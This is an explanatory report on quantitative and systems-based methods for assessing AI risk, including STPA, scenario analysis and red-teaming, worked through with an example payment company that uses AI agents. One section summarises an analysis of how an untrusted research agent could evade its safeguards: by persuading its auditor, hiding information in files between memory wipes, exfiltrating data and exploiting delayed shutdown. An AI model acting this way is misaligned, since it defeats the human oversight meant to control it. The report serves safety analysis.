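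Assessors then trace paths in both directions. Fault trees help them work back from a harm to its causes, and event trees help them work forward from a cause to its possible consequences. They split each path into steps, for example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Each probability after the first is conditional on the previous step having happened. Assessors can account for shared causes when they estimate these conditional probabilities, but they still have to recognise those causes.

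Assessors choose from nine likelihood levels and six severity levels rather than estimating exact probabilities. The likelihood levels run from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion. With bands this wide, the elevenfold error from treating the two checkers as independent would usually move a scenario by about one level. Several such errors in one chain could move it much further.

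The summary of results uses the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of the average, so that mild scenarios can't hide a serious one. But ten scenarios with a common cause can then get the same headline result as a single scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity. It would show that there are ten, but not that they would all happen at once.

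Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and hard to validate. They leave modelling correlated failures across several AI systems to future research, and describe it as the most crucial need in measuring uncertainty. Their method makes assumptions easier to find and challenge, but it doesn't yet provide the number the payment company most needs.

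### Problems that current models have not solved

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It focuses on catastrophic misuse of AI and some ways of losing control of it, but many of the problems it describes also apply to smaller systems. The most basic problem is that traditional methods require analysts to specify in advance how a system can fail, which analysts can't do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

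Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of parameters. Estimating them all could add more uncertainty than it removes, so the experts saw a reason to keep models small.

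Bayesian networks offer a partial solution. In these diagrams, the probability of each event depends on the events that directly influence it. Arrows from a shared base model to both checkers can show that a flaw in the model makes their failures more likely but not certain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks over fault trees because they can use ranges instead of single figures and don't need a history of catastrophes. Analysts can use ranges in fault trees too, so the greater advantage is probably that Bayesian networks can represent influences weaker than a strict AND or OR.

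In a Bayesian network, an event with ten yes-or-no influences can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination of influences. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain feedback loops. Most current models, whatever their form, describe one attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

Even a well-built model may underestimate the total risk, because it includes only some possible scenarios. Several workshop participants therefore thought many current results were best read as lower bounds. Such results can help a company compare fixes, but they can't show that a system is safe enough. Nobody can check the models against the catastrophes they describe, since those haven't happened.

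Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the expected damage but all put the same fix first, decision-makers can have more confidence in that fix. This is sensible only if the models' assumptions are different enough. Five risk models that all assume checkers fail independently could agree because they share that assumption, just as three agents can agree because they share a base model.

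### How wide the estimates are

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify AI misuse, and it shows how uncertain such estimates remain. It models nine kinds of cyberattack with Bayesian networks, following the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each network estimates annual damage using the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

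An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the networks multiply the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. Where either of two techniques is enough, they use

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B),

which assumes that the techniques succeed independently. If each works half the time, the result is 75%. If the same defence stops both, the true figure is 50%. Ignoring a shared cause therefore makes an OR gate look too likely, whereas it makes an AND gate, like the one joining the two checkers, look too unlikely.

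Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would increase the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They also had a language model make the estimates while playing five different experts. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed far more and were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when a risk model multiplies the quantities together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the dollars lost per success were each 70% lower, the total would be 2.7% of the higher estimate (0.3³ = 0.027), or 37 times smaller.

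The human estimates varied more for more capable AI, and a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the results. The other eight networks relied on the language model's estimates, which one human expert reviewed for implausible values. Two of the nine networks showed AI reducing the risk, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their figures for the best available AI date from October 2025, so they describe weaker models than attackers can use now.

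A wide range for β can still be enough for a decision. Suppose the payment company has grown and expects 20 bad drafts a year, each of which would cost $400,000 if it got through. The expected annual loss from frauds that both checkers miss is $800 if they are independent, about $8,600 if β is 0.1 and about $40,000 if β is 0.5. If phoning suppliers costs $5,000 a year and would stop nearly all these frauds, it is worth the money if β is above roughly 0.05. Since both checkers use the same base model, the company has good reason to make the calls without waiting for a more precise estimate of β.

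## Scenario analysis

Scenario analysis means writing out specific sequences of events that could lead to a loss and examining each one. Scenarios can include the delays, misunderstandings and feedback loops that fault trees handle badly. The two main ways to produce scenarios are to derive them from a diagram of who controls what, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and to have experts write plausible stories that lead from a cause to a harm.

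### An STPA of the payment system

STPA treats accidents as failures of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. In the first, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the payment company, one loss is paying someone it doesn't owe, and one hazard is a payment queued for an account the supplier doesn't control.

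In the second stage, analysts draw the controllers, which can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. Each controller takes control actions and relies on feedback:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | Blocks a supplier's bank account | Phone calls from suppliers |
| Drafting agent | Drafts a payment | The invoice and the supplier's record |
| Each checker | Approves a draft or objects to it | The draft and the supplier's record |
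| Payment software | Releases the money | The checkers' verdicts |

In the third stage, analysts look for unsafe control actions. They ask whether each control action could cause a hazard if the controller doesn't take it, does take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. Duration hardly applies to a single bank transfer, but timing does, because the payment software could release money after the supplier has lost control of the account.

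In the fourth stage, analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Here is one for the late release:

- On Tuesday, both checkers approve a genuine invoice, payable to the account on file.
- On Wednesday, the supplier phones to say that a fraudster has taken over that account. The clerk blocks it within minutes.
- On Friday, the payment software sends out the week's approved payments. It looks only at the checkers' verdicts, finds no objection, and sends the money to the fraudster.

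No component has failed. The invoice was genuine, the checkers were right on Tuesday, the clerk acted promptly, and the software followed its rule. But the software relies on a three-day-old verdict and never receives the clerk's block, so its "process model" (STPA's term for its picture of the situation) is out of date. The company could fix this by making the software check the supplier's record again just before releasing the money. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to AI systems that learn by trial and error, counts writing such safety requirements as a fifth step.

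A table of component failures would probably omit this case. An analyst drawing a fault tree might find it, but STPA requires the analyst to ask about the timing of every control action, so they are less likely to miss it.

STPA is less suited to finding common causes because it examines control actions one at a time. The shared base model isn't in the table. The company could add the model's vendor as a controller whose control action is to update the model. Analysts would then ask when an update could be unsafe, which would lead them to the case where all three agents change on the same evening.

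### Scenarios written as stories

In narrative scenario work, experts start with a cause and write down each plausible next step until they reach a harm. For the payment company, a fraudster might rent the same base model and practise until one fake invoice fools it. On Friday evening the fraudster sends 40 versions in the names of 40 suppliers, each for $9,000, just below the amount that needs a manager's signature. All three agents accept them because they share the base model's weakness, and nobody notices until Monday.

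An analyst using STPA's four questions might not think of an attacker who practises, or of 40 fraudulent invoices arriving at once. The scenario also gives a concrete example of a common cause. A risk register might score one $9,000 fraud as minor, but the 40 in this scenario cost $360,000 in a weekend. A limit on weekend payments to new accounts would reduce the loss even if the fraud fooled every agent.

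Darius and colleagues work in a similar way on a larger scale. For their electricity scenario, they first describe the grid and its main components, then four patterns that could emerge among the agents running it. In one, trading agents copy each other and make prices unstable. In another, agents develop their own form of communication. In a second scenario, about social welfare, agents might come to score people even though no one designed a scoring system. The researchers record each risk as it comes up and sort them into categories at the end. Because each risk on the list comes from a scenario, readers can examine the mechanism behind it.

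### STPA applied to an AI company

Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for research on its own confidential code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so it adds several safeguards. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent look for suspicious work, and a human auditor inspects some of it. Other software wipes the agent's memory between tasks, and a team of developers can shut everything down.

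The analysis lists six possible losses and 18 hazards. To demonstrate the method, Mylius traced one loss, the theft of intellectual property, to one hazard, the agent sending confidential data outside the company. Mylius then wrote scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

| Unsafe control action | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| The team delays a shutdown after the agent tries to send data out | The company wants to finish urgent research, and security staff lack the authority to insist |
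| The memory wipe doesn't work | The software has a bug, and nothing checks that the wipe succeeded |
| An audit finds malicious work trustworthy | The agent has persuaded the auditor through a channel that exposes the auditor to its arguments |
| The agent stores information in files between wipes | It makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit, and nobody looks for a pattern |

Only the second scenario needs a faulty component. In the first, the shutdown mechanism would work if anyone used it in time. Mylius argues that unstructured methods can miss such causes. The leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but none describes a systematic way to search for hazards.

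The demonstration doesn't show how much a workshop would have missed. Mylius compared the results with a sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario. The sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so it could be expected to leave out some causes. No second team spent the same time on the problem without STPA. The company was also hypothetical, so nobody can say which of the scenarios would occur in practice. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

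Google's trial of STPA on the reliability of its services provides some evidence of practical value. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If they worked half-time, the pilot took five person-months, which is little for Google. But they made that judgment with hindsight, and companies are more likely to publish pilots that go well.

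Language models could make the method cheaper. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main constraint on wider use of STPA and presents a tool in which a language model helps with the analysis. The tool's developers also ran STPA on it and found that someone could steer the results by tampering with the system description, and that the tool's rules could change between runs. The payment company would have a further problem if it used its agents' base model for the analysis, because a model that can't recognise a certain kind of fraud may also omit it from the scenarios it writes.

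### Controls that drift together

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI developer, based on public documents from real companies, whose coding agent can change the company's own software. With one of the methods, they read published safety frameworks as if they were early design documents and looked for missing pieces. They found, for example, a named authority that could expand the use of a model, but no matching authority that could restrict it.

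Analysts use the other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to examine how normal variation in people's work could add up to harm even if every control works as designed. One of the results for the imaginary developer concerns correlated failures. The same set of policies governs how engineers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and what triggers an alert. Over several months, permission exceptions accumulate, someone removes alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more code to check but no more time. Each change is reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, and they all weaken the controls.

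Suppose a fake invoice has to get past the payment company's two checkers and a phone call to the supplier, and each misses 10% of fakes independently. One fake in 1,000 then succeeds. If pressure to pay suppliers faster raises all three miss rates to 20%, eight in 1,000 succeed. If it raises only one of them, two in 1,000 succeed. A manager who reviewed each control separately would see three modest changes and could easily miss the eightfold increase.

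A new base model can also make controls outdated suddenly. STPA helps somewhat because, as Mylius points out, its diagram makes it easier to see which control actions a change affects.

Carlucci and colleagues haven't shown that such drift is happening at any company. They applied the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is meant for observing how people really work, only to published descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. They declined to rank their findings because likelihoods estimated from public information would look more precise than they are. A company that replaced its ranked list with STPA would therefore still have to decide what to fix first.

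### The student experiment

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Twenty-one students, divided into three groups of seven, wrote safety requirements for the software in train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each group used all three methods, each method on a different system.

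| Method | Mean recall | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, but "recall" has a narrow meaning here:

recall = requirements found with one method / requirements found with all three methods.

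STPA's score of 0.443 is relative to the requirements the groups wrote between them, so it doesn't measure the share of real hazards that STPA found. If the groups wrote 100 requirements in total, the score would be the same whether the system needed 100 or 1,000.

The three averages also add up to exactly 1. This should happen only if no two methods produced the same requirement, or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. Three groups studying the same train doors would almost certainly have produced some of the same requirements, so the scores are probably each method's share of the total output. A method could then score higher by leading people to split one requirement into several.

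STPA took 32% longer than fault trees but produced 92% more requirements, so it produced more requirements per hour. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless conclude that fault trees and FMEA seem more efficient, because they took less time. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time.

The students had little experience of safety analysis and only two hours of training in each method. Engineers who have drawn fault trees for years might do much better with them. The experiment also produced only three reports per method, all from the same three groups. For a company whose staff are new to all three methods, it is a reason to try STPA before FMEA. But it didn't compare STPA with a top-ten list, and train doors are much more predictable than AI agents.

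### Checklists and reading procedures

A longer series of experiments compared checklists with "scenarios", used there in a different sense to mean procedures that tell a reviewer how to read a document. The experiments are still relevant because they test whether it helps to give people a method of searching as well as a list of things to find.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, ran the first of these experiments with 48 graduate students. The students looked for faults in the specifications of a water-level monitor (42 known faults) and a car's cruise control (26 known faults). Every reviewer received a classification of faults. Some also received a checklist, and others one of three procedures. The researchers had made the procedures by replacing checklist items with instructions for carrying them out, so the procedures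 covered only kinds of fault that the checklist also covered.

A checklist for the payment company might include the question "Do all agents use labels consistently?" A reviewer could glance at the instructions and answer yes. A reviewer following a procedure would list every label, ask the person who wrote each agent's instructions what each label means, and compare the answers. That would almost certainly reveal that two people understood "confirmed" differently.

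The students with procedures found more faults than those with the checklist. According to a summary from the University of Maryland, they were better at finding the faults their procedures targeted and no worse at finding others. Porter and Votta got the same overall result with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*). *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) reviews these two studies and three other replications, which had less favourable results.

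| Experiment | Participants | Did procedures beat the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 48 | Yes |
| Lucent | 18 | Yes |
| Bari | 30 | No |
| Strathclyde | 50 | On one of two documents |
| Linköping | 24 | No |

A later analysis that combined the five experiments found inconsistent effects. It suggested that reviewers in the two American experiments knew the notation better and were more familiar with cruise control, which was less common in European cars. This is possible, but it couldn't be tested with the data.

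The Maryland summary describes the replications, including the one from Bari, as consistent with the original findings. That is wrong about the advantage of procedures but right about checklists. In the Maryland, Lucent and Bari experiments, reviewers with a checklist did no better than those without one. Braz and colleagues found much the same when they gave security checklists to code reviewers.

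Regnell and colleagues also tested whether reviewers who read from different points of view find different faults. They had 30 students read as a user, a tester or a designer, with ten in each role. The roles made no significant difference to which faults the students found. The payment company should therefore not assume that giving three analysts different roles will produce a varied set of scenarios, just as it should not assume that different prompts will make three copies of a model fail independently.

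### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a short list with scenarios. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for developers of models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. It specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
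- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks from their models. They must then develop scenarios for each risk they identify and use those scenarios in their risk modelling.

This combination avoids some of the problems of using only a list or only scenarios. The four specified risks set a minimum, so a signatory can't drop harmful manipulation as OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Signatories must also look for other risks, so they can't treat the four as complete. And a developer who has to write a scenario for "loss of control" must say who loses control of what, and how.

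The Code leaves developers to judge how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. The chapter says appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, but there is no settled standard for a good set of scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues also object that the Code doesn't define loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Two developers could write about quite different events under that heading, and regulators would struggle to compare their scenarios.

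The chapter covers models, not the AI systems that other companies build with them. It places no duties on the payment company, which is much better placed than the model's developer to foresee what its three agents might do together.

Following the Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules are binding, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

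The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives guidance on who should do the work. The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. This could help with a gap Carlucci and colleagues found in public frameworks, where several safety tasks, including assessing catastrophic risks, had no named person or team. It is too early to tell whether the Code's scenarios have uncovered risks developers would otherwise have missed.

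### The effect of vivid detail

Detail makes a scenario more convincing, but every added detail makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because an invasion is only one of the ways relations could break down.

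The story about the 40 fake invoices has a similar problem. Suppose it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The whole story then has a 33% chance of happening (0.8⁵), and with ten such steps it would have an 11% chance. A manager who finds every step believable may still think the whole story is more likely than not.

A vivid scenario can therefore distort how a company spends its budget. The payment company might buy a defence against weekend attacks and neglect the Friday release of blocked payments because it makes a less interesting story. Analysts can guard against this by estimating how likely the general outcome is, such as "a fraudster gets several payments at once", before anyone writes the details. STPA makes this easier because, as Mylius describes it, analysts can set priorities after identifying the unsafe control actions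 and before writing scenarios for them.

A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. Making the software recheck the supplier's record costs very little and prevents every version of the Friday scenario, so the company doesn't need to estimate how often it will happen.

### Deciding when to stop

The number of possible scenarios has no natural limit, though STPA limits part of the search. The payment company's diagram has seven control actions if each checker's approvals and objections count separately, and four questions about each makes 28. But one unsafe control action can have any number of causes. It is reasonable to stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new safety requirements. For example, if ten more scenarios about late payments all lead to the same recheck, the company can stop adding scenarios about late payments.

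Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams from the same documents and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record people's judgments so that others can check them. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, and advise readers to treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

A company can make use of these differences by having two analysts work separately. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults remain in a document from the overlap between reviewers, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose the first analyst finds 20 scenarios, the second finds 15, and 10 appear in both sets. The second has found half of the first analyst's scenarios, and so has perhaps found half of all there are. The estimated total is

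20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they have found 25, so about five are probably missing.

This works only if the analysts find scenarios independently and no scenario is much harder to find than the others. If both analysts have the same training, or both are language models built on the same base model, they will tend to find the same obvious scenarios and miss the same obscure ones. With 14 scenarios in common instead of 10, the estimated total falls to about 21, the number they have already found, so the search would look finished even if dozens of scenarios remained. The payment company would do better to pair a safety engineer with someone from accounts payable, who may know that blocked accounts come up most weeks and that payments always go out on Fridays.

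## Red-team discovery

Red-teamers run the system and watch what it does, so they can find failures that nobody imagined, which scenario analysts cannot do. For example, a tester who sends the payment company's agents a hundred unusual documents may happen to include an unreadable scan and see the payment go through.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. AI developers now use the term for two different activities. In list-led red-teaming, testers try to trigger each of a set of known harms. In open-ended red-teaming, they start from what the system can do and investigate anything that looks strange.

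### Tests that start from a list

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores its automated tester's coverage against a list of six threat categories, counting how many the tester triggers. If a system could fail in ten broad ways, a tester could get a perfect score without triggering four of them. The study also measures how much each finding differs from known attacks. This rewards new methods, but a new method that triggers one of the six categories doesn't add to the list.

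A list can also limit which failures testers recognise. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to judge whether an attack has worked. Keyword lists miss ideas that aren't on them, and classifiers struggle with new kinds of harm unless their training data was diverse. Suppose the payment company's automatic judge flags only payments to accounts that aren't on file. If a tester triggered the Friday release of money to a blocked account, the judge would wrongly record that the system had passed the test, because the account is on file.

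A longer list reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe one test collection with more than 100 sub-risks. They also report that a tool that writes new tests as it runs found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of tests did. The tool didn't necessarily find more kinds of unsafe behaviour, though, and fixed tests have the advantage that a company can repeat them on every new version and compare the results.

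### One cycle of red-teaming

The payment company would begin by setting the scope. It should start from harms, such as money going to the wrong party or a genuine supplier going unpaid, and let testers use any part of the system to cause them. A scope such as "test the drafting agent for prompt injection" would exclude the payment software and every failure that needs no attacker.

Next, the testers probe a copy of the system that can't move real money. They send it ordinary invoices, strange ones and hostile ones, and when something odd happens they change one detail at a time to find out why. They need to repeat each probe because language models don't always respond the same way. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack's success rate may differ from one session to the next.

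An automatic judge can then assess thousands of results, but staff should reread a sample of those it passes. If it passes 1,000 and staff find two failures in a sample of 100, the 1,000 probably include about 20 failures.

The testers then group their findings into types. A company can check whether a few easy types dominate with the Gini–Simpson index, a measure of diversity from ecology that *ASPIRE* (2026) applies to red-team findings. In its basic form it is

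1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of findings in type k. It gives the chance that two findings picked at random, with replacement, belong to different types. Ten equally common types score 0.9. If one of the ten makes up 55% of the findings and the others 5% each, the score falls to 0.675. Rare types hardly affect the index, so it can warn testers that they are repeating themselves, but it can't tell them what they have missed.

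Finally, the company fixes what it can, adds a test for each new type of failure, and reruns the old tests in case a fix has broken something else. The results of an open-ended search then go into the next round's list and give the company a reason to revise its risk register.

### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

The fullest published account of red teaming inside one company is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team up to October 2024. They advise testers to start from possible impacts and work backwards to the attacks that could cause them, as an analyst draws a fault tree from its top event.

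They also distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they "measure preexisting notions of harm". When new models became more persuasive, for instance, the team explored a harm that existing tests didn't measure well. It connected one of the models to speech software and showed that the combination could hold a scam conversation from start to finish.

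Some of the problems the team found had little to do with AI. One video-processing application used an outdated component that allowed server-side request forgery, a weakness OWASP's web list had covered for years. The supply-chain entry on OWASP's AI list might have led a careful tester to the component, but someone looking only for ways to fool the model would have missed it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automation helped cover more risks, but they still wanted people to judge content in specialised subjects such as medicine, account for cultural differences, and assess how a chatbot treats someone in distress. They recommend repeated rounds of attacking and fixing. They say the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, so the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

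In this report, red-teamers describe their own experience. It shows that they can find new harms and weaknesses spread across a whole system, but not how often they do, because it doesn't count the findings that an existing list would have missed, and no second team tested the same products using a list.

### The case for public red-teaming

In-house testers may share their employer's idea of what counts as harm. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, take up the criticism that such teams favour developers' categories over those users might suggest. The payment company's developers would probably list fraud and leaked data. A small supplier might worry more about a checker that keeps rejecting its invoices until the supplier can't pay its staff.

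Kennedy and colleagues also discuss the complaint that popular classifications are too general to guide a test in a particular setting. They describe three public exercises in 2024 that were meant to address both problems.

| Exercise | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| NIST pilot, online | 457 enrolled; open to any adult living in the US | Three language models, in scenarios about meal planning, travel advice and film spoilers |
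| Security conference, in person | Chosen from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot | Office software from four model owners, against six risk categories |
| Singapore challenge, online and in person | Participants from across Asia-Pacific | Bias in nine countries and languages |

These exercises changed who did the testing more than who defined the harms. The organisers of the pilot chose its three scenarios, and the testers at the conference worked from six categories in an existing classification. The organisers did ask those testers to assess how useful the classification was, a good way to find gaps in a list. But choosing the highest scorers from a contest may have favoured people who were good at triggering harms the organisers had already named.

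The paper describes the designs and argues for them but gives no counts of findings, so it can't show that members of the public found harms that in-house teams would have missed. Researchers could test this by giving a public team and an in-house team the same system for the same number of hours, with no list of harms, and counting the types of harm that only one team found.

### Testing models and testing systems

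Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teamers concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook harm that emerges when models, users and surroundings interact. They call tests of the model "micro-level" red-teaming and want developers to add "macro-level" red-teaming, which covers a system from the first idea to retirement.

Macro-level red-teaming can begin during design, before there is a system to attack. The team asks how components might interact unexpectedly and what happens outside normal conditions. At the payment company, a micro-level tester could spend weeks trying to fool each of the three agents, find them all quite robust, and miss the fault. Someone who asked during design what the payment software does when both checkers are silent could find it in a minute.

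Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument and a framework but no new data, and their description doesn't fit every red team. Microsoft's team already attacks whole systems, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that results from testing a model alone may not apply to the product.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Whatever method a red team uses, it has to decide when to stop searching. If the team keeps finding types of failure it has seen only once, there are probably more to find.

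Suppose the payment company's testers have 200 findings that fall into 40 types. They have seen 12 of the types once and 6 of them twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new type:

types seen once / findings = 12 / 200 = 6%.

To see why, we can shuffle the 200 findings and look at the last one. Its type is missing from the other 199 only if that type occurs once in the whole set. This is true of 12 of the 200 findings.

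The 6% is the chance that the next finding is a new type. If only one test in 20 produces a finding, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is 0.3%.

A second formula, Chao1, estimates how many types the testers haven't seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) traces it to work by Anne Chao in 1984. It is

(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12.

If a search of this length finds a rare type λ times on average, the probabilities of finding it zero, one and two times are roughly e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. When every rare type has the same λ, the expected number of types never seen exactly equals the square of the expected number seen once, divided by twice the expected number seen twice. In this example λ is 1, so the testers should have missed about as many types as they saw once. If some types are rarer than others, the true number of unseen types is higher,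 so the estimate of 12 unseen types is a lower bound.

The testers have therefore found at most about 40 of 52 types, or 77%, although those 40 account for an estimated 94% of future findings. The 94% is more relevant to a company worried about everyday errors, but the 77% matters more if one of the unseen types could bankrupt the company.

Neither figure is precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate. With N independent findings, and with 95% confidence, the estimate is within

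1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

of the true chance. For 200 findings, this is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee only rules out a true chance above 42%. The formula has to hold for any possible pattern of types, and the real error is usually much smaller. But to guarantee a margin of five points, the company would need more than 10,000 findings.

### When the assumptions fail

Both estimates assume that findings are independent random draws, that the system stays the same, and that the categories are fixed. Red-teaming tends to violate all three assumptions.

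Good testers don't sample at random. A tester who gets a faded scan past the checkers will try ten more faded scans. Suppose the team follows up the 12 types it has seen once until it has seen each of them twice. No type would then have only one finding, so the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 6% to zero, although the team had learned nothing about the types it hadn't seen. A tester who earns a bonus for each new type has an incentive to avoid repeats, which pushes the estimate up.

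The system also changes during testing. If the company replaces the base model after 100 findings, an estimate from all 200 mixes the old system with the current one. The new model may have failures that the old one couldn't have had. Repeated rounds of fixes cause the same problem, as can a vendor's update to a rented model, which may go unnoticed.

How analysts group findings affects the estimates just as much. If they decide that the 12 types seen once are really six types seen twice each, both estimates drop to zero. If they treat every finding as unique, the estimated chance of a new type becomes 100%. The company therefore needs a grouping rule before it starts counting. For example, two findings could belong to one type if the same fix would prevent both.

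The estimates also cover only what these testers would find if they carried on in the same way. The 6% therefore excludes any failure that none of them would ever trigger, including those that fraudsters might find by looking in different places.

The company can meet some of these conditions by separating the search for failures from the estimate. Skilled testers can search however they like, while someone else runs a random sample of past invoices through one fixed version of the system and bases the estimate only on those results. The estimate measures how well the company knows the failures that occur in ordinary work, but not what a determined attacker might find.

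### Recent estimates for AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the idea from situations absent from a model's data to those with too few examples to rely on. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use it to tell developers of AI agents when they can stop testing.

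They deal with a problem that the simple formula ignores. A team that recalculates its estimate after every test, and stops the first time the number looks good, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session is below some threshold u. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by

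1 + λ(u − new),

where "new" is 1 if the session contained a new type of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ is now the size of the bet.

With a threshold of 10% and a bet of 0.5, the gambler's money grows by 5% after a session with nothing new and shrinks by 45% after a new failure. If the true chance of a new failure is exactly 10%, these cancel out on average (0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1), and if it is higher, the gambler tends to lose. While the chance stays at 10% or more, the probability of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. A gambler who reaches $20 has good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%, no matter how often anyone checked. In this simple version, that takes 62 sessions in a row with nothing new. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so early failures lower the result less.

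Li and colleagues tried the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had grouped into 538 types. The chance of an unseen type started at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. Certifying with 95% confidence that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Even with that assurance, a company that ran 1,000 sessions a day could meet dozens of new types of failure on the first day.

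Checking every session carefully is also expensive. A variant that used a cheaper automatic judge and audited part of the judge's work reduced the average number of careful labels from 3,045 to 896, but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

The experiment met the method's assumptions by design, since the researchers drew sessions at random from a fixed collection. Testers can also oversample some tasks if they know by how much. If half of the payment company's tests used scans but only 5% of real invoices were scans, each new failure on a scan would count as 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for fraudsters, who choose their invoices to get past the checkers.

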